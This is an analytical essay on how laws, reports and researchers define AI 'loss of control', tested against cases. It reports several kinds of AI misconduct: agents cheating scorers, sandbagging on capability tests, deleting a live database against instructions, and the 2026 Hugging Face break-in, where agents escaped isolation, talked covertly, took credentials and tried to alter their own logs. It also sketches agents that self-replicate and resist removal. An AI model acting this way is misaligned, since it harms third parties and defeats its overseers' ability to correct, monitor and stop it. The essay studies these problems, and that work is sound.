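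Other publications differ on what counts as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "systemic loss of control risks" in its section on loss of control, and notes that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly independent AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists "complete marginalization of humanity" among the possible results of a permanent loss of control, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario ends in roughly the same way.

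*Gradual Disempowerment* describes losing control "of our own civilization" but, as Chin and colleagues observe, doesn't explicitly call this AI loss of control. It could happen while every AI system still obeyed its owner, if competition among the owners left everyone else without influence. People would have lost control of AI as well only if the owners, like the bank's directors, could no longer correct their systems or accept the consequences of switching them off.

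## How do laws and official reports define loss of control?

Eight influential laws, proposals and reports deal with loss of control, and none requires the AI system to be as intelligent as a person. Their definitions differ on what people lose, whether they can get it back, and whether anyone has to be harmed.

The two International AI Safety Reports, both chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, define loss of control similarly but differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The January 2025 edition described general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the first part but required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

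Suppose an AI system has spread through a country's data centres, and engineers know they could stop it by cutting the power for a month. The 2025 definition may not apply because they have a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 definition does because that path would be ruinous. Stix and colleagues at Apollo pointed out that the 2025 wording left such cases open. Suppose instead that nobody can see how to stop the system until a student finds a cheap fix two weeks later. People had no clear path to regaining control during those two weeks, yet regaining it turned out to be neither costly nor impossible.

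The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. As quoted by Barrett and colleagues, it refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it doesn't require the loss to last. The code lists possible origins of these risks, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties on such risks apply mostly to models at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. This capability threshold is set relative to other AI models rather than to people.

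California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. The law requires developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with a very large amount of computation, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. One kind of incident is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Another kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

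The longest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour meets the definition, including acting against instructions, going beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines loss of control as "advanced AI systems" coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The wording in the 2025 edition was "advanced AI systems such as AGI". AGI was only an example, but without it the definition no longer mentions any level of intelligence.

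The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in 2024, treats loss of control as a future risk. It describes AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The committee's 2025 update added a principle of preventing loss of control.

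| Text | Kind of system | Intelligence level named | What people lose | Can they regain control? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | General-purpose AI | None | Anyone's control of the system | No clear path | None stated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI | None | Anyone's control of the system | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | None stated |
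| EU code of practice | The most advanced general-purpose models | None relative to people | Ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Possibly | None in the definition |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | None | Not defined | Not stated | Death or bodily injury |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Any AI system | None | Obedience to instructions, rules, scope, goals or oversight | Not stated | Only in the last of seven behaviours |
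| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Advanced AI | None | Human control of the system | No clear path | None stated |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | Autonomous general-purpose AI | None | Adequate oversight | Not stated | Unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences |
| China's framework (2024) | Future AI | None | Control, which the AI tries to seize | Not stated | None stated |

The International AI Safety Reports define loss of control as AI systems operating outside "anyone's control." A stolen model doesn't meet this definition, because the thief can direct it even though the developer no longer can.

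The 2026 report covers only active loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the same definition word for word but also includes "accidental" cases in which people become so dependent on AI that they can't switch it off.

### Naming a level of intelligence

If a definition said that only a superintelligence can cause a loss of control, it could now be read in the United States as covering AI systems in general. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports the order's reasoning that today's leading systems go well beyond what people had in mind when they coined the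 old term.

But the order doesn't set a higher bar. The law firm commentary *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that, for now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve objectives people have set, so the term may well include spam filters. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

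On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It doesn't appear to define the term either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a single page setting out four layers of controls and audits, and the long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* contain no definition. One commitment concerns control: companies should have safeguards to stop their models hacking or gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways. Like Russell's red lines, it describes a behaviour without specifying a level of intelligence.

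If Congress adopted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and required companies to report only losses of control of superintelligent systems, official records would show no losses of control until someone built a superintelligence, even if many less capable systems had escaped. The records therefore couldn't be used to determine whether losing control of AI requires systems smarter than humans.

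If reporting duties, budgets and emergency powers all depend on the term "loss of control", events outside the definition will probably get less attention, whatever they are called. People who would reserve the term for superintelligent systems can reply that officials could still count lesser escapes separately, as "incidents". That would be fine if companies had to report incidents too.

Officials would also struggle to check in time whether a system had passed the threshold. The Singapore Consensus defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can accomplish "any cognitive work far beyond human level". An examiner would have to test every kind of cognitive work and judge answers that are far better than any person could produce. It could take years to find out whether a business strategy or a new drug was as good as the system claimed, although some answers are easier to check than to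 produce. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof that they could never have found.

The system might not cooperate with the examiner either. The 2026 report describes experiments in which AI models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. These models were not superintelligent, and a superintelligent system would presumably be better at hiding its abilities.

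Naming a level of capability is more reasonable when the purpose is to ban something, because developers need to know what they may not build. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word "superintelligence" this way. A lower level would be easier to test. The Singapore Consensus describes AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, which implies that it can do most economically valuable remote work. An examiner could give a sample of remote jobs to the system and to experienced workers, then compare the results.

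The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines artificial superintelligence roughly as AI that can match or exceed people in most domains, work independently for long periods and potentially improve itself in ways that could get around human control. This is much closer to what others call AGI. But the bill defines loss of control separately, and that definition applies to any AI system.

### Listing dangerous capabilities

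Instead of a general level of intelligence, a definition can name the particular abilities a system would need to escape. The 2026 report lists seven, which it doesn't claim are the only ones:

1. Agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, carrying out plans, using tools and delegating tasks in spite of obstacles.
2. Deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own objectives.
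3. Theory of mind: working out what people believe and want, and predicting how they will reason.
4. Situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that somebody is testing it.
5. Oversight evasion: getting round monitoring or disabling it.
6. Persuasion: convincing people to do or believe something.
7. Autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

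None of the seven descriptions requires a system to be better than people. An ordinary person has most of these abilities to some degree, and a simple computer worm can copy itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define all seven by what a system observably does, without assuming it is conscious. This makes the list easier to use than the Chinese framework's mention of self-awareness, which has no accepted test.

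In the 2026 report, a loss of control requires the abilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. The report divides opportunity into criticality, access and permissions. For an AI agent at an electricity company, criticality is how much depends on the grid it works with, access is whether it has a connection to the grid's controls, and permissions are the commands the company authorises it to give. The company could take away the agent's permission to open circuit breakers without making it any less intelligent.

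A list like this helps answer an objection to Russell's phrase "sufficiently capable machine". The phrase is circular if "sufficiently capable" means only "capable of causing loss of control". A definition that Stix and colleagues quote from the Gladstone Action Plan has the same problem. It describes an AI system that becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Any system that escapes was capable enough to escape, so the definition would cover the same events without the words "so capable".

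The circularity matters little after an event, because investigators can see whether people lost control without first measuring how capable the system was. It is a serious problem for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company must decide before it can see whether the model escapes. "Fragile" sounds just as circular, since it means likely to break when struck, but a glassmaker can break a few samples and learn something about the rest. Similarly, a developer can put a model in a sealed copy of an office network to test whether it can get round the monitoring. "Sufficiently capable" then means something that people can check in advance, at least for networks like the one tested.

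It is unclear where to set a capability threshold for loss of control. Somani and colleagues report no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on how safeguards might affect those capabilities. The 2026 report adds that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand, so even if a threshold were agreed, people might not recognise that a system had crossed it.

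Suppose a system must succeed at seven steps to escape. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each step, its chance of escaping is 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. At 90 per cent a step it is about 48 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 93 per cent. A developer who tested each step separately would see steady improvement while the chance of a complete escape rose from 8 to 93 per cent. Real attempts wouldn't follow this formula exactly, because one success may make the next easier and the system may be able to retry a failed step.

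Testing for propensity is even harder, because a system that can detect a test may behave well only while being tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that when Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results weren't reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

Because of this uncertainty, Stix and colleagues set aside capabilities and propensities and focus on what companies can already decide: where to deploy a system, what resources to give it and what to authorise it to do. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. This can reduce the danger without anyone having to determine what level of capability is too high. But they warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more permissions, so this approach may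 eventually depend on capabilities too.

### Describing the outcome

Most of the eight texts define loss of control by its effect on people's control, and leave the cause open. Critch and Krueger similarly define prepotent AI by whether people can stop it. Aviation has used this kind of definition for decades. Accident investigators classify an event as loss of control in flight when the crew can no longer control the aircraft or it departs from its intended flight path, whether the cause is ice, a broken rudder or a confused pilot.

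Aviation also distinguishes loss of control from harm. If a crew unintentionally flies a sound aircraft into a mountain hidden by cloud, investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain", even though everyone on board may die. If an aircraft stalls and the pilots recover, they have lost control for a few seconds without hurting anybody. Loss of control can therefore be temporary in aviation, whereas under the definitions in the International AI Safety Reports it nearly has to be permanent.

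Pilots can also measure how far they are from normal flight. Industry guidance on recovering from an "upset" has traditionally used figures such as a nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or wings banked more than 45 degrees. An AI agent told to "improve our website" has no comparable baseline. If it rewrites the home page, its owner may not know whether this was a deviation or good work.

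Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering to judge whether a system is under control. Engineers first set limits, called safety constraints, that the system must stay within. If it goes outside those limits, control has been lost, even if every part worked as its designers intended. For example, the website's owner could forbid the agent to spend more than £500, open new accounts or alter its own activity logs. Anyone could then check whether it had complied. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AGI or superintelligence.

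Limits like these can cause false alarms. If the agent spends £501, its owner has lost control of it by this standard, even though the breach is minor. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the company's 30,000 AI agents together perform 3 million actions a day, and one action in 100,000 goes against an instruction, the company has 30 losses of control a day under the bill's wording, or nearly 11,000 a year. Most would be trivial, such as saving a report in the wrong folder. The bill would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is, and under this definition the department might find that it happens every day.

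The last behaviour on the bill's list is acting unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might decide that the whole list refers only to harmful behaviour, but the wording doesn't clearly require this.

Stix and colleagues' worry about crying wolf applies here, because officials who receive 11,000 reports may miss the one about an agent that tried to disable its monitoring. Requiring serious harm would remove most of the false alarms, but also useful warnings. For example, SB 53's category for a loss of control causing death or injury wouldn't cover a model that copied itself to outside computers if engineers deleted every copy before anyone was hurt. The category for deceiving the developer might, depending on how the model copied itself.

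Aviation deals with false alarms by using more than one category. Under international rules, an event is an accident if someone dies or the aircraft suffers major damage, and a serious incident if it nearly ended that way. The only difference is the result, and investigators study both. A law on AI could likewise keep a broad definition of loss of control, require a full investigation only of serious cases, and ask companies to log the rest. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction with its deception category, which requires no injury.

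Definitions that require control to be nearly irrecoverable are reasonable for deciding what to fear most, but poor for deciding when to begin an emergency response. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. An emergency plan that starts only when there is "no clear path to regaining control" starts when it is least likely to succeed. Somani and colleagues also find that companies' safety policies contain no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

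Whether people can recover also depends on how well they have prepared. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that security engineering can make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible in some cases, for instance by fitting energy facilities with physical shutdown mechanisms that only people can operate. The same behavior by the same AI system might therefore cause a permanent loss of control in one country and a very expensive but temporary one in another. A definition based on outcomes can account for this because it doesn't assume that the danger depends only on the AI system. But testing the system alone couldn't show which outcome to expect.

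### Counting training computation

Laws also often define which developers they cover by the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model belongs in the most demanding category if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. SB 53 covers models above 10^26, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers of models above that same threshold to take part in its evaluation programme.

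These thresholds are a rough guide to which models are capable enough to deserve attention, not a definition of loss of control. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which they can't do with test scores, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

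Training computation becomes a less accurate guide to a model's capability as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance with a language model had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years. A developer could then match a model that had only just crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations while using about 10^25, too few for the law to apply.

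Training computation is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. The 2026 report notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting models use more computation while they work on an answer. SB 53 counts the computation that developers use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of the three thresholds counts the computation that customers use to run the model, though running it for longer, or in thousands of copies, could greatly affect how well people can control it.

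Lawmakers have allowed for some of these problems. The European Commission can place a model trained with less than 10^25 operations of computing in the category with stricter rules, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it doesn't belong there. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

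A threshold based on training compute does not account for how people use a model, wherever the threshold is set. The smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a tenth of the European threshold. A water company could connect it to its pumps and leave the staff no way to override it. The staff would then have lost the ability to direct the model or shut it down, as the EU code describes, even though the model is well below all three thresholds.

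## Which incidents and scenarios count under each definition?

The water company's staff have lost control of their AI under the EU code, but not under a definition that requires superintelligence. Some real events also count under one definition but not another. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo tried to work out what counts as loss of control by looking at the disasters that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, from the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of the 40 remaining scenarios were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four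 of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war.

Stix and colleagues wanted to rate each scenario on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping whatever it has already set off. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes partway along, which is separate from standing the fallen ones up again.

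The paper uses economic cost as a stand-in for severity and duration, because disasters that are worse or last longer usually cost more. It uses existing estimates of similar disasters for half of the 12 scenarios and its own rough calculations for the rest. The estimates range from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, which is nearly five times what the world economy produces in a year.

To separate serious events from minor ones, Stix and colleagues borrowed a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011 the department treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. This gave them three degrees:

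- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but costs less than about $1.4 billion and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually do it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues don't count a deviation as a loss of control, although they think some deviations may be early warnings of one.

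Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios on a graph with one axis for severity and another for persistence. The scenarios gave so little information about persistence that the researchers used the same cost estimate for both axes, so all 12 lie along a diagonal line. The graph therefore has no separate place for an event that did enormous damage in an hour and then stopped, or for one that did little damage but went on for ever.

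The scores are also easy to misread because the scale is logarithmic. An event costing $1 scores 0, one costing $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion line is at 62, and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios is at about 71. An event costing $10 million would score 47, almost half the score for extinction, although it would cost 55 million times less.

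All 12 scenarios lie above the line, and Stix and colleagues conclude that nothing below it counts as "loss of control". This is weak evidence about what the term means. They mention that most of the works they reviewed never use the term, so those works can't show how people use it. People who write about the dangers of future AI also have little reason to describe small accidents in detail. The finding does show that researchers mostly worry about very large disasters.

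Stix and colleagues could also have set a lower threshold. They chose the highest one they found, while the Department of Homeland Security used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent attacked a power grid and caused $200 million of damage, the attack would be a national-level event by the department's threshold but only a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. They say that none of their boundaries is exact.

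### A cheating model and a deleted database

Five tests are worth applying to particular cases: Apollo's degrees, a rule that only a superintelligence can cause a loss of control, Russell's sentence, and the definitions in the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the EU code. Russell's sentence isn't really a definition, but we can use it as a test by asking whether the machine gathered resources or defended itself against interference.

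AI models often cheat on tests, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked during training to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a flaw in the testing system, submitted a copy of the original software and received a high reward. OpenAI discovered this later when it reviewed its training records.

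The agent wasn't superintelligent, and it didn't try to gain resources or stop anyone from correcting it. OpenAI could retrain it or fix the test, so the case doesn't meet the 2026 report's definition either. But the EU code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, and this one didn't do what OpenAI had told it to do. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, the code's definition covers cheating on a test.

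They don't think the code's drafters meant it that way. The code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through it. One model cheating on one test can't do that, so whether it counts as loss of control depends on whether you read the definition alone or with the rest of the document.

A coding agent from the software company Replit did more harm in 2025, when it deleted an entire live database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues say that regaining control was simple. Recovering lost data can be much harder than stopping an agent, but a user who has stopped the agent has regained control of it even if the data is never recovered.

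The five tests give the same results here as for cheating. The agent disobeyed a direct instruction, so the EU code covers the case if you read it literally. The agent didn't defend itself, its user easily regained control, and the loss was far below $1.4 billion.

*Signals in the Noise* describes a similar accident in December 2025. Amazon Web Services gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage. If an agent like this had run a hospital's records, an outage that long could have killed patients, but the accident would still have been brief and easy to end.

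### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release.

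Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

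Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. The agents don't seem to have wanted freedom or power for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get round, so the attack did nothing for their scores. A few agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical.

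Hugging Face and OpenAI regained control at different times. According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company still didn't know then whose AI was responsible.

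OpenAI took longer. Its agents had been online, outside their limits, for 11 days before a security alert on 19 July led it to notice suspicious activity and begin stopping the test runs. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, during earlier training, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later dealt with a related security problem didn't know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

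The evidence for these events is good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and they say they disclose anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they concentrated on the week up to 13 July and didn't check OpenAI's own report, so the only account of how OpenAI found and stopped the agents after that is the company's own.

OpenAI apparently had a working off switch the whole time but didn't know it needed to use it. If losing control means losing the power to stop a system, OpenAI kept control, though it lost oversight. In practice, however, the switch didn't protect Hugging Face while nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

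The agents fit Russell's description fairly well. They gathered passwords and access to computers because these were useful for their task, and they found a new way to communicate after OpenAI had unknowingly deleted the old one. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions, although Wijk and colleagues found that they did this to fool the scorer, not people. Resistance to being shut down is the part of Russell's argument that matters most for keeping control, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent resisting when the company began to stop the runs.

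The case doesn't meet the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI later paused some of its training and moved staff to security work, which it says delayed its research at significant cost. But those measures were meant to prevent another incident, and stopping this one was much less costly.

The EU code's definition, read literally, clearly applies because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents. It is less clear whether the case also meets the code's conditions for a systemic risk. Hugging Face distributes models and software to developers worldwide, so tampering with them could have spread the damage widely, but the company found no sign of tampering. According to a summary of the damage in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents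 opened was five datasets connected with the test.

On Apollo's scale, the break-in is probably a deviation. Nvidia agreed within weeks to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, so damage of $1.4 billion would have been more than a tenth of the purchase price. Neither company has reported damage close to that. Yet "relatively easy to contain" is an odd description of agents that took over part of their developer's own network before anyone noticed. The damage was small, but the agents were fairly persistent, and Apollo's single cost figure can't measure both.

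The break-in is also connected to ordinary cheating. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the testing system, and that these attempts became more common during the run. It thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. If so, Stix and colleagues were right that some deviations are early warnings, and a company would be wrong to ignore them because they weren't "loss of control".

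### Agents that nobody can remove

Suppose 5,000 AI agents escape from a company and rent servers around the world under false names. They pay the rent by doing freelance work online and committing minor fraud. Each agent is about as capable as an average office worker. When the police shut down some of the agents, the others replace them. The fraud costs its victims $50 million a year, but the agents do no other harm.

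*Signals in the Noise* reports that, as of June 2026, AI systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities an agent needs to escape and acquire resources by itself. If agents no smarter than people did this, the superintelligence rule would exclude the case because of their limited intelligence. Russell's wording would include it. So would the EU code, because nobody could direct the agents or shut them down.

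The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition would include it too, if removing the agents was impossible or required something as drastic as closing most of the world's data centres. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses this definition to exclude anything short of a catastrophe, but these agents would meet it without causing one. The paper partly recognises this in a footnote, which says cases where nobody can regain control will vary in severity. It also warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on many devices, ready to restart when people become less vigilant.

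These agents don't fit well into any of Apollo's degrees. At $50 million a year, the fraud would take 28 years to reach $1.4 billion, so the agents would begin as a deviation. But a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, and nobody can contain them. If Stix and colleagues had scored severity and persistence separately, this case would have scored low on severity and high on persistence. A government would surely want to know about it, because a population of agents that people can't remove could become much more dangerous if it grew or if somebody gave it better models.

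### Takeover and gradual reliance

A takeover by a superintelligence counts under all five tests, so it doesn't help us choose between them. On Apollo's scale, it would be a strict loss of control if it killed everyone, but the classification is less certain if people survived under the machine's permanent rule. Stix and colleagues base the strict category on existential catastrophe, which includes destroying humanity's long-term potential, and permanent rule by a machine would probably destroy that potential. But they exclude the disempowerment of humanity from their study because they consider it too uncertain.

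For the same reason, Apollo's degrees don't cover gradual reliance on AI, though Stix and colleagues acknowledge that losing control can be a "creeping problem" and that it may be hard to tell when control was lost. The bank that could no longer lend without its AI wouldn't count under Russell's wording or the 2026 report's definition, because the AI did nothing to protect itself.

The EU code might count the bank's case as a loss of control. The directors could have shut down their AI only by doing the bank too much harm, and it is debatable whether that means they had lost the ability to shut it down. A better reason to say they had lost control is that they could no longer reliably modify the system, since nobody at the bank could tell whether a change had worked.

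The table shows how each case fares under the five tests. The EU code's column uses the literal reading of its definition.

| Case | Superintelligence only | Russell's wording | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU code | Apollo's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cheats on a test | No, the model is far less capable | No, it doesn't gather resources or defend itself | No, its developer can correct it | Yes, it can't be relied on to do as told | Deviation, very little harm |
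| Agent deletes a database (2025) | No, the agent is far less capable | No, it disobeys but doesn't defend itself | No, its user easily regained control | Yes, it ignored a direct instruction | Deviation, limited harm |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (2026) | No, the agents even misunderstood their own test | Mostly, they gathered access but apparently didn't resist shutdown | No, OpenAI could stop them once it knew | Yes, OpenAI couldn't reliably direct them | Deviation, known damage far below $1.4 billion |
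| Agents that nobody can remove, limited harm | No, each is about as capable as a person | Yes, they gather resources and survive shutdowns | Yes, if removing them is extremely costly or impossible | Yes, nobody can shut them down | Unclear, low severity but high persistence |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Yes | Yes, it gathers resources and prevents interference | Yes, nobody can regain control | Yes, nobody can direct it or shut it down | Strict if everyone dies, probably strict if people survive |
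| Gradual reliance | No, unless the AI is superintelligent | No, the AI doesn't resist | No, the report treats it separately | Possibly, if people can't afford to shut it down | Not covered |

The superintelligence rule and the 2026 report both exclude all three real cases. The rule excludes them because the systems weren't superintelligent, and it would exclude similar systems however long they stayed free. The report excludes them because people regained control without extreme cost. If OpenAI's agents had copied themselves to thousands of computers and nobody could remove them, the case would count under the report's definition but still not under the rule.

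### What people called the 2026 events

Many people called the break-in a loss of control. Booth (2026), in the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw it as the first real-world case of the loss-of-control scenario that researchers had long worried about. Booth also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, calling it a wake-up call about the risk of losing control of powerful AI systems. His description fits Apollo's taxonomy, in which an event can be a serious warning without being a loss of control.

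OpenAI has been more cautious. It called the break-in a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and wrote that models were reaching a level "that could allow for real loss of control". Both phrases suggest that it doesn't consider the break-in itself a real loss of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to misalignment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, also called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

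In September 2026, the European Commission was looking into an incident from May in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over a German website. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He was answering reporters, not giving a legal ruling, but his remark fits the literal reading of the EU code better than Apollo's narrower one.

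The same difference in vocabulary appeared when OpenAI found that its agents had bypassed security controls on US government websites. OpenAI called these cases "model misalignment", whereas Business Today's *US agencies hit as OpenAI bots bypass website security controls* refers to a "string of loss-of-control incidents". Both descriptions can be right, since misalignment can cause a loss of control.

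Some critics deny that an AI went out of control. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people at OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, that saying the model "went rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. OpenAI had told its agents to act like hackers.

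Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, stresses instead how much the agents did by themselves. He told KTVU that nobody seems to have directed the attack and that it was the most autonomous hacking by a language model so far. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack inside a test, but they attacked a real company.

Cools and Klingebiel are right that OpenAI is responsible, but that doesn't settle whether it lost control. Schneier, a security expert, compares the break-in to the Morris worm and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. The worm was a student's experimental program that got loose on the early internet in 1988. It had no intelligence, yet the student who was to blame for releasing it couldn't stop it.

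What people call these events also affects who hears about them. Booth reports that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the break-in, because California's and New York's AI incident reporting laws set such a high threshold for harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure.

Without such a duty, outsiders may learn of an incident long after it happens. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal. *Signals in the Noise*, published five days later, reported that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss of control. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, writes that OpenAI says it discovered the break-in only on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The government has found no evidence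 that the agent saw patient records. Stone describes the case as a company losing control of its own software.

Investigations were still under way in October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the break-in and that Senator Richard Blumenthal had separately demanded answers. The break-in was a loss of control under the definition in the two senators' bill, because the agents went beyond their intended scope and broke their operators' rules.

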